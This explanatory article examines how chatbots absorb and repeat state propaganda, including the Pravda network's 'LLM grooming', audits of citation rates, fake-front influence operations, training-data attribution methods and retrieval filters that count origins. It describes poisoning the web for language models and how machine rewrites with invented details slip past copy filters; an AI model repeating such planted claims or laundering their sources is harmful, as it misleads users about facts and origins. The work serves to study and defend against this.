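The pro-Russian Pravda network, named after the Russian word for truth, produces no original reporting. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The sites have addresses such as NATO.News-Pravda.com and Denmark.news-pravda.com, and about 40 present themselves as news sites for particular Ukrainian cities and regions. One statement from a Russian ministry can therefore appear on sites that seem to belong to several countries. Viginum, a French government agency, traced the network to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

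Few people read these sites; one of the English-language ones had about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year and suspects that its real audience is AI systems. The nonprofit calls the tactic *LLM grooming*, which means flooding the web with a claim so that language models will pick it up.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes the network's 2024 output as 3.6 million articles spreading 207 false claims. That would be about 17,000 articles per claim, but the network republishes so much pro-Kremlin material that many of its articles must contain none of the 207 claims.

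The claims can gain credibility before a chatbot retrieves them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia pages cited Pravda sites. It also reports that answers from ChatGPT and Gemini included content from these sites without mentioning the network's links to Russia.

### Grooming or a lack of better pages

Two audits in the spring of 2025 differed widely on how often chatbots repeated the network's false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that they did so in a third of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, put the figure at 5%.

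| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| False claims or questions | 15 claims, each worded three ways | 13 questions |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The rates of linking are much closer than the rates of repeating the claim. Wording probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it. NewsGuard also included requests designed to produce disinformation, and it counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caution.

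NewsGuard defends testing the leading and malicious wordings because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe or to write propaganda. That is a fair reason to test them, but readers can't tell from a single average over all three wordings how chatbots respond to neutral questions.

NewsGuard also says that later tests give different results because fact-checks appear and companies update their systems. These changes may have helped the chatbots in the later study, although some of the claims in NewsGuard's audit were already old. The network had been spreading them at various times since April 2022.

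NewsGuard's 33.6% is the share of answers that repeated the Pravda network's claims, whether or not they drew on the network. It amounts to 151 of 450 answers. Only 56 of the 450 linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim, and some of those 56 rejected the claim, so at least 95 answers repeated a claim without such a link. Some of these may have come from the two chatbots that never cite sources. In others, the chatbot may have found the claim in Russian state media, learned it in training or accepted the premise of the question.

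Alyukov and colleagues think the links to Pravda resulted from *data voids*, subjects on which reliable pages are scarce. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these linked to Pravda. Five questions came from NewsGuard, and 14 of the 160 answers to those linked to Pravda. The other five asked about details in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers linked to Pravda.

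The chatbots also differed widely, which the average does not show. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. An auditor who counted only links would have rated Gemini one of the safest of the four.

The data-void explanation fits the links well, but the study doesn't rule out grooming. The narrow questions were also the ones that matched Pravda stories, so the effects of scarce coverage and closely matched wording are hard to separate. Grooming through training would not normally produce a link. The two explanations are also compatible, since a network that republishes almost everything will sometimes be the only one to cover a subject, whether or not it planned to. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects,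 and that Pravda does not. Lawfare argues that both processes are at work, with some false claims spreading into search results and others planted for AI systems to find.

In 30 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, the chatbots did not support the claim, but they rarely explained what kind of site they were citing. Only one of the 30 answers explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated the Pravda pages as one side of "conflicting reports".

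### Newer tests of state propaganda

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with 30 questions, half neutral and half leading, about false claims that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search engines did worse than the chatbots, and the AI summaries above search results did worse still. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim. Google objected that such questions are rare.

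One of the failures was a case of source laundering. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The false attribution came from a video that imitated the magazine and had been spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. A warning that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

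The think tank Demos studied how language models handle claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. *AI Manipulation*, a page by Miller, one of the Demos researchers, reports a total of 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 52% rebutted them and 31% used them without mentioning their source. Of the figures in these audits, the 31% is the closest to a rate of source laundering. A critic writing in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts the one-in-six result but not the conclusion that Russia had deliberately rigged websites to influence AI models.

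*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the research group Global Disinformation Index (GDI), examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims on pro-Kremlin sites. GDI deliberately chose subjects without mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, but many of these answers attributed it or warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (roughly 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (roughly 34% of all its answers).

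One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting a single source, the defence ministry. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

GDI also tried blocking 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers with these sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the false claim as before (10 and 13). The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result is what one would expect if other sites had copied the same claims.

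### Partisan sites that look like local news

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on subjects covered by 12 partisan websites that imitate local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. NewsGuard's analysts published the results in Politico in September, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes them. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer noted that a site was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, one of these sites was the only source cited in the text, although other sources appeared in a list at the end.

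ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8% (17 of 24 answers), and Grok the lowest, at 29.2% (7 of 24), so one answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four points. The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts suggested that the difference might reflect how often the sites published rather than any bias in the chatbots.

NewsGuard wrote its questions from the sites' own recent coverage, so the 48.2% rate does not apply to election questions in general. The near-total lack of warnings is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because about 81 answers cited one of the sites and each could have mentioned the site's politics. When a chatbot gives only a site's name, readers can mistake a campaign's message for local reporting. *The Alaska Independent*, for example, sounds like a local newspaper, but Novaknown's *Election Chatbots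 Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that American Independent Media was behind it. *The Alaska Navigator* belonged to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans.

NewsGuard has a financial interest in such findings because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But journalists elsewhere found similar problems. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin in contested House races, while Google's products did not promote them. The Washington Post tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide run by one man. According to the results quoted by Werdmuller (2026) in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, ChatGPT cited the guide in 22% of its election answers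 and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofits but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

### A research centre and seven journalists

Other operations invent the institution or reporter behind a claim. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described two, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed.

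The Russian operation ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators apparently controlled the centre through an invented person and recruited local staff who did not know whom they were working for. Much of the centre's published material was genuine research by these staff. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. Anyone who judged the centre by its published work could have rated it reliable, because the research was genuine and the centre misrepresented only its ownership.

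The Iranian operation used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). A reader, or a program that counts authors, could mistake the seven bylines for independent corroboration. OpenAI could connect them partly because it could see how the operators used ChatGPT. An outside auditor with only the published articles would have found this much harder.

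A similar front, openly suited to chatbots, appeared in the United States. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed think tank, funded by Israel, whose website published a hundred reports in nine days, none with a byline. A retrieval system could count these as a hundred separate documents even though they all came from one website.

### What a count of citations leaves out

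An audit records which pages a chatbot cited on a particular date. That record does not show whether the pages support the sentences beside them or whether they are independent of one another. None of these audits counted how many separate origins the cited pages had. An answer with links to a Pravda site, a Russian news agency and a blog that copied the agency could therefore score better than an answer with one Pravda link, even if all three pages repeated the same statement.

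Citations are also an incomplete record of retrieval. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing any sources, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources it had used.

The influence of training is even harder to measure. If a chatbot repeats a false claim without a link, it may have learned the claim in training or read a page that it didn't cite. Developers could say whether their training data included the Pravda network, and a few do. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, reports that the model's developers removed the network's sites. This would not remove copies of the same claims on other sites. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers told NPR that fact-checks in the training data, by contrast, may greatly improve a model's answers.

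To work out how often ordinary users meet such sources, one would need to know what they ask:

share of all answers affected = share of questions on such subjects × rate in the audit

If one question in 500 concerned a subject covered by the partisan sites, NewsGuard's 48.2% rate would amount to about one in 1,000 of all answers. Only the companies know the real share of such questions, and Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to publish aggregate figures. Even a small share could matter in a close local election, where a voter may have few other sources.

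These audits also do not measure what people believe after reading an answer. Some readers ignore citations, some recognise a partisan site and some trust a claim because they see a newspaper's name. Researchers could test this by showing people the same answer with and without a note on who owns the cited site, then asking how likely the claim is to be true.

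## Training with source labels, and tracing answers to training data

When a chatbot answers from memory, an auditor has no cited page to check. Researchers have tried to provide a source by training models to name the document behind an answer, and by searching the training data after the model answers. Either approach can find a document that states the claim, but finding the document where the claim began is harder because neither approach uses a record of who copied whom.

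### Source-aware training

*Negation Neglect* showed that a model can easily learn a claim without learning the warning attached to it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each document its own identifier, inserted it into the text and trained the model to predict the identifier as well as the text.

The researchers continued pretraining TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100,000 synthetic documents, each combining facts from two to four biographies of invented people. A document might state where one person studied and where another worked. Each document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, with the people in random order, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

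Next came instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests. The researchers showed the model questions with their answers and identifiers, and training maximised

log P(answer | question) + log P(identifier | question, answer)

These questions covered only half of the documents, and the main test used the other half. The model had therefore been pretrained on the tested documents and their identifiers, but never trained to cite them.

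Placing the identifier once, at the start or end of a document, gave poor results. When it comes at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole text, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those correct answers, so it got both right about 42% of the time. But the repetition made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A single identifier at the end also worked if the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it, but this made the answers longer.

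The model also had to be trained on each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Copying a document's facts into other randomly chosen documents improved the answers but not the citations. This is discouraging for ordinary web text, where a claim is usually repeated on other sites, each of which would have its own identifier. The main test also didn't address copies, because every fact appeared in only one document and so had only one correct citation.

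### Citing real documents from memory

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced invented biographies with Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that the models could not have seen before. They identified each document by its title and allowed the models they trained to cite only titles in the collection.

Appending the title to each passage achieved little, so the researchers had other models write extra training material from the documents. Some of it consisted of questions about the contents of a named document, which trained the model to recall facts from a given source. The rest consisted of answers with citations that combined passages from several documents, which trained the model to name the source of a fact. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5.

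| Training on the documents | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Titles appended | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Titles and extra material | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

The Wikipedia figures start high partly because an article's title is often the name of the thing in the question, so a model can guess the title. On the other collections, the extra material accounted for most of the improvement. It also made the training text about seven times as long, which would be very expensive for a full pretraining set. A 14-billion-parameter version did better, but only 31% to 41% of its citations were correct.

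The model memorised titles much more easily than it learned to cite them for its answers. When the researchers appended titles and repeated the training many times, the model could name an invented document 74.6% of the time when given the document's full text, but only 6.0% of the time when given a question and the model's own answer. With the extra material, these figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

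These results don't show whether a model can find a claim's origin. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicates before training so that each document had one stable title. For the Wikipedia and web questions, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the statement, so a reworded reprint of a press release would have passed. For the other two collections, only the question's source document counted, even if another document supported the answer equally well.

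A citation is also no sign that the model used the cited document. In tests of answers based on retrieved pages, *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that the larger models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the pages.

### A web address before each document

A page's address is an easier label to obtain, because most crawls already save it. In *metadata conditioning*, developers place such information before a document during pretraining. The best-known version is MeCo, introduced in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025). For the first 90% of training, each document follows its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10% omits the addresses so that the model also works normally when a user doesn't supply one.

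A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion, a saving of 33%. Conditioning also gave users some control over the model's output. The model got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when the address of a trivia site came before them, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

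Later studies found that the benefit depends on prompt length. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with full page addresses. After 60 billion tokens, it matched a standard model trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7. They also tried MeCo's schedule but did not reproduce its gain, possibly because they used different data and tests.

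Training with metadata labels can make a model much worse at completing very short prompts that have no label. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages with grammars they controlled, and labels that revealed some or all of the rules behind each string. Given the first five symbols of a string and no label, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time. Models trained with the two most detailed kinds of label did so 7% and 0% of the time. With 25 symbols or more, they did about as well as the model trained without labels. A model that can read the rules from a label apparently gets less practice at working them out from a few symbols. Nobody has shown a drop this large on real text.

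Faster learning with source labels doesn't show that a model can name its source. MeCo leaves the address out of the loss, so training never rewards the model for predicting it. Gao and colleagues got the same average score, 56.7, when they replaced each address with a random string. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together, which a meaningless string does just as well. Control over output shows only that the model can go from an address to a kind of text, whereas a citation requires going from a claim to an address.

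Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained a model to predict a document's URL by placing the URL after the text. The average test score barely changed, at 46.8 compared with 46.7 for standard training. But the tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, and none measured whether the model could identify where a fact came from.

### Searching for the answer's words

Tracing an answer afterwards needs no special training, but it does need the training data. OLMoTrace, described by Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes what it trains them on. For the largest of these models, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The system searches them in five steps:

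1. It finds the longest word sequences in the answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data. A sequence cannot run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the sequences least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. An answer of 450 tokens would keep at most 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each sequence. If more than ten contain it, the system picks ten at random.
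4. It merges overlapping sequences, and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the whole answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average because the developers sorted the training text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. The sorted index puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the program does not have to read the whole collection.

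The user can then read the passage in context and usually find the page's address. This helps with checking a fact, but Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither evidence that the document caused the answer nor a citation that supports it. A model may have learned the claim from a page that worded it differently. The same weakness affects code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often lost the true source of longer passages after their variables were renamed.

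Because the third step chooses documents at random, if a press release and 39 reprints all contain the same sentence, the press release has only a one in four chance of being among the ten documents shown for that sentence.

### Estimating which documents changed the answer

*Influence functions* address cause more directly by estimating how much the model's loss on an answer would change if developers removed one training document and retrained the model. Retraining once for every document would take too much computation, so the method uses a shortcut. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains it.

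Suppose training has reached a point where the gradients of all n documents balance, so that no small change to the weights would lower the average loss. Removing document z upsets the balance, and the weights move until they reach a new one. How far they move depends on z's gradient and on how sharply the loss curves. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on answer q gives the change in that loss. Apart from a factor of 1/n, which is the same for every document, the result is

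influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) are the gradients for the answer and the document, and H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature for every pair of weights. A positive score means removing the document would make the answer less likely. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it.

The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with language models. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores are still useful. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction, and confirmed that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether three influence methods could find the sentences. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant to the answer but did not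 always contain the fact or construction. The researchers also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

Tracing is even harder when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 50 invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents taught each one. The TRAK method found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because each fact involved a distinctive name.

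Part of the problem is that standard methods average over a whole document, although only a few words state the fact. The usual loss also gives those words little weight once the model has learned them. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word,

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p/(1 − p)]

At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size without the factor. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test, these changes raised the share of right documents that a simple method found from 1% to 100%. But the test counted all 50 documents that taught the fact as right, and the score does not show which came first.

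Different attribution methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports the claim of influence they want to make.

### Four documents about one filter

Suppose a model answers, "The new filter removes 99% of the lead in tap water," and its training data contains four documents about the filter: the company's press release, a news story that rewrote the release, a second news story that copied the first but cut the attribution, and a blog post that reworded the second story. The last column gives invented figures for how much the loss on the answer would rise if developers removed each document alone and retrained the model.

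| Document | Wording | Longest match | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Our new filter cuts lead in tap water by 99%. | 4 words | 0.1 |
| First news site | The new filter removes 99% of the lead in tap water, the company said. | 11 words | 0.3 |
| Second news site | The new filter removes 99% of the lead in tap water. | 11 words and the full stop | 0.4 |
| Blog | Lead levels fall 99% with this new filter. | 2 words | 0.1 |

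OLMoTrace would show only the second news site, because that site's page contains the entire answer, including the full stop, and OLMoTrace drops any shorter match inside a longer one. The first site's page would not appear because its sentence continues with a comma, even though it is the only news report that names the company as the source. The press release would not appear either.

The second news site also has the most influence in this example. This is plausible because documents worded like the answer tend to have similar gradients, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which influence scores mostly reflected wording rather than meaning. The result can be correct and still not identify the origin. The press release's influence score estimates what would happen if it were removed from the training data while its three copies stayed. Finding the origin requires asking what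 would have happened if the company had never issued the press release, in which case none of the four documents would exist.

Copies also make one another's influence look smaller. If only one of the four documents is removed, the model can still learn the claim from the other three. The increases in loss from removing each document separately therefore add up to only 0.9, although removing all four together might raise the loss by 5.

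Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* by training 1,000 models, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers. Some answers were unique, while others came in five versions that differed by a word or so. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on its own text by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. The models still learned the answers with near-duplicates better and reproduced them much more closely, even though each record seemed to contribute less.

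The same experiment suggests a way to detect copies. The most influential document had on average 9.1 times as much influence as the next one for unique records, but only 1.3 times as much for records with near-duplicates. A narrow lead is therefore a reason to look for other versions of the text, though it does not show which is the oldest. *DataDignity* (2026), which ranks possible source documents for an answer, also presents its results as evidence for a person to inspect rather than proof of what caused the answer.

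### What developers have to disclose

Outsiders can't run these searches on most commercial models, because the companies keep their training data private. Two laws now require some disclosure. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

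The European Commission's template for the summary asks providers to name the large public datasets they used and to describe licensed data, user data and synthetic data more generally. For pages they crawled themselves, they must name their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

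California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. A few kinds of systems, such as those for national security, are exempt. The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and the kinds of data in them. It must also state when the data were collected, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they include copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material.

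Huang and colleagues mention the EU rule as a reason to develop models that can cite their training data, but the rule does not require anyone to trace answers to that data. A summary might show that a model's training data included Common Crawl and the two news sites, but the filter company's small website could easily fall outside the top 10% of domains. Even a complete list of domains would not show which page contained the claim about lead, whether that page remained after duplicates were removed, or which site copied from which.

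Tracing a claim would require a record of each document's address, its capture date and a list of its near-duplicates, including those the developer discarded. Someone who found the second news site through OLMoTrace could then look up the first site's version and see the words "the company said". The press release would still be missing from that list if its wording was too different for the software to link it. Capture dates would help only partly, because a crawler may save a page months after it went online.

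## Retrieval that counts origins instead of documents

Before a retrieval system adds articles to the prompt, it has the text of each one and usually the address and date. It can then look for copies, group them into chains and give the model one report from each chain. This requires no access to training data and no change to the model.

### Six articles about one filter

Suppose a search for the new water filter returns six articles. All the details are invented.

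| | Article | Date | Lead removed | Comparison with earlier articles | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newspaper's rewrite of the press release, with "the company said" | 3 March | 99% | No match | A |
| 2 | News site's copy of article 1, without "the company said" | 4 March | 99% | Word overlap of 0.85 with article 1 | A |
| 3 | Another site's copy of article 2, last paragraph cut | 5 March | 99% | Word overlap of 0.75 with article 2 | A |
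| 4 | Blog's machine rewording of article 2 | 6 March | 99% | Word overlap of 0.04, but only 2 of its 8 names and figures are new | A |
| 5 | Consumer magazine's own laboratory test | 12 March | 71% | 7 of its 10 names and figures are new | B |
| 6 | News site's trimmed reprint of article 5 | 13 March | 71% | Word overlap of 0.80 with article 5 | B |

The software processes the articles in date order. It adds an article to an existing chain if the wording, or the names and figures, largely match those of an article already in that chain. Article 5 matches no earlier article, so it starts chain B.

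The model then receives only articles 1 and 5. Four of the six documents gave 99% and two gave the other figure, but now each figure is in only one report. The prompt also shows that one figure came from the company and the other from a laboratory. The model still has to judge which figure is right.

The system keeps the other four articles outside the prompt, with their dates and the article each one matched. This record shows how widely a claim spread and helps an editor find every copy if the company withdraws the figure. Removing the copies also leaves room in the prompt for results from another search. That matters if the first search returned six versions of the company's claim and no laboratory test, because filtering alone would then leave a single article.

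It also matters which article represents a chain. Metales and colleagues use the earliest, which in this example keeps the words "the company said". But the earliest article in the search results may not be the origin. If the search had missed article 1, article 2 would have represented the chain without the attribution. A copy can also contain something new, such as a chemist's comment in the last paragraph, which the model would not receive.

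### Finding copies in different words

Because their word comparison missed every machine rewrite, Metales and colleagues added a test of whether an article contains new names and figures. Software extracts a set E of names, dates, amounts and quotations from the first 2,500 characters of each article. The novelty of a later article r compared with an earlier article o is the share of r's items that o does not contain:

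N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

The software treats r as a copy if this score is below 0.4. The blog in the example scores 2/8, or 0.25, and the laboratory test scores 7/10, or 0.7.

The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on which of three language models wrote them. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 74% when the researchers told phi4 to add invented names, numbers and quotations. The test wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of articles that two of the researchers had labelled as independent reports of the same event.

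The test did badly on ordinary journalism, flagging only 17% of 63 pairs in which both articles drew on the same source, such as an agency story or press release. A journalist who rewrites a press release usually adds names and figures from elsewhere, and these make the article look new. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have caught 30% of these pairs, but it would also have flagged five of the 100 independent ones.

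Matching names can also mislead. An article reporting that the company had withdrawn its 99% figure might contain almost the same names and numbers as the article that announced the figure, so the software could discard the correction as a copy.

A long chain gives an attacker several chances to get past the filter. If the test misses each rewrite independently with a probability of 9%, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. When phi4 wrote ten versions of each of 20 articles, the actual risk was lower because most of the missed rewrites came from the same few articles. At least one version got through for three of the 20 articles, and for ten of the 20 when phi4 added invented details.

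### What filtering kept out

Metales and colleagues built the filter for a small model that keeps training on news. As reports arrive, another language model, the *judge*, reads the reports of each claim and decides whether to accept it. The small model then trains on the accepted claims. The researchers used 500 true claims and 171 false ones, mostly about invented people. They assumed that half of the true claims had one source each and the rest had two or three.

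They first simulated the stream of reports, using the filter's measured error rates. Accepting any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains let in 57% of the copied lies, because the word comparison usually missed at least one of ten copies and counted it as a new source. Under this rule, an attacker can make a lie more likely to be accepted by sending more copies.

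Showing a judge one report per chain worked better. Across four judges, acceptance of copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least, as it tends to accept a single report anyway.

The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran the filter on them. The table shows the percentage of claims accepted.

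| Method | True claims | False: reprints | False: rewrites | False: rewrites with invented details | False: colluding outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| phi4, one per chain | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 30 |
| Two chains, no judge | 50 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 99 |

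The result for reprints is partly circular. The researchers had found these chains with the same word comparison the filter uses, so the filter was almost certain to link them again. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, and they are nearly as good.

Filtering lowered phi4's acceptance rate for true claims by 2.4 points and Llama 3.2's by about 10 points. The number of reports influences Llama 3.2 more, so removing copies of a true claim also removed much of what had led it to accept the claim. Both judges had rejected about half or more of the true claims before filtering.

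The small model also learned fewer of the reprinted lies about invented people, 16% when phi4 judged one report per chain compared with 82% when phi4 judged all the reports. The improvement came from phi4 rejecting more lies, since training on every copy of an accepted lie instead of just one made almost no difference.

The filter did nothing against collusion, in which two outlets agree on a lie and each publishes its own version. Neither copies the other, so the software has nothing to link. Metales and colleagues suggest looking outside the text, at agency credits, ownership registers and publication times. Ownership registers would show that two newspapers have the same owner, but they would not reveal a private agreement between separate owners.

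The tests were also simpler than real retrieval. The judge read only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim, and every report repeated the names in the claim. Nobody has yet run the filter on false claims that arose and spread naturally in the news.

### Telling a model to count each source once

A simpler approach is to leave all the reports in the prompt and tell the language model how to count them. Shao and colleagues tested this in their setup with two origins and six reports, each right 65% of the time, where the exact answer is known. The instruction was "for each source, use only its earliest original report and count it once".

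Suppose all six reports support a claim that was equally likely beforehand to be true or false. If they are verbatim copies of two independent originals, the exact probability that the claim is true is 0.78, and the instruction gives the same answer. If all six err independently, the exact probability is 0.98, but the instruction still gives 0.78 because it discards four useful reports.

The researchers measured error as the average squared distance between a model's probability and the exact one. A positive number in the table means the instruction reduced this error.

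| Model | Independent reports | Verbatim copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | +0.030 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost no error before the instruction. They followed it in all 744 cases with independent reports, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points (the square root of 0.044). Claude Haiku 5.5 normally gave copies too much weight, so the instruction made it more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent.

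GPT-6 Luna gained 0.014 with independent reports, although it gave the answer that the rule requires in only 165 of the 744 cases. To see how this is possible, let b be the exact probability, f the answer that the rule gives and q the model's answer after the instruction. The model's error is then

mean of (q − b)² = mean of (f − b)² + mean of (q − f)² + 2 × mean of (q − f)(f − b)

The terms on the right are the rule's own error, the model's departure from the rule, and a term that is negative when those departures tend to bring the model closer to the exact answer. For GPT-6 Luna they were 0.044, 0.034 and −0.013, which add up to an error of 0.065. Before the instruction, its error was 0.079 because it tended to stay too close to the starting probability. Its error fell even though it followed the rule badly. The two strongest models followed the rule perfectly but their errors rose, so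 a developer who checked only whether a model followed the instruction would choose it for the models it harmed.

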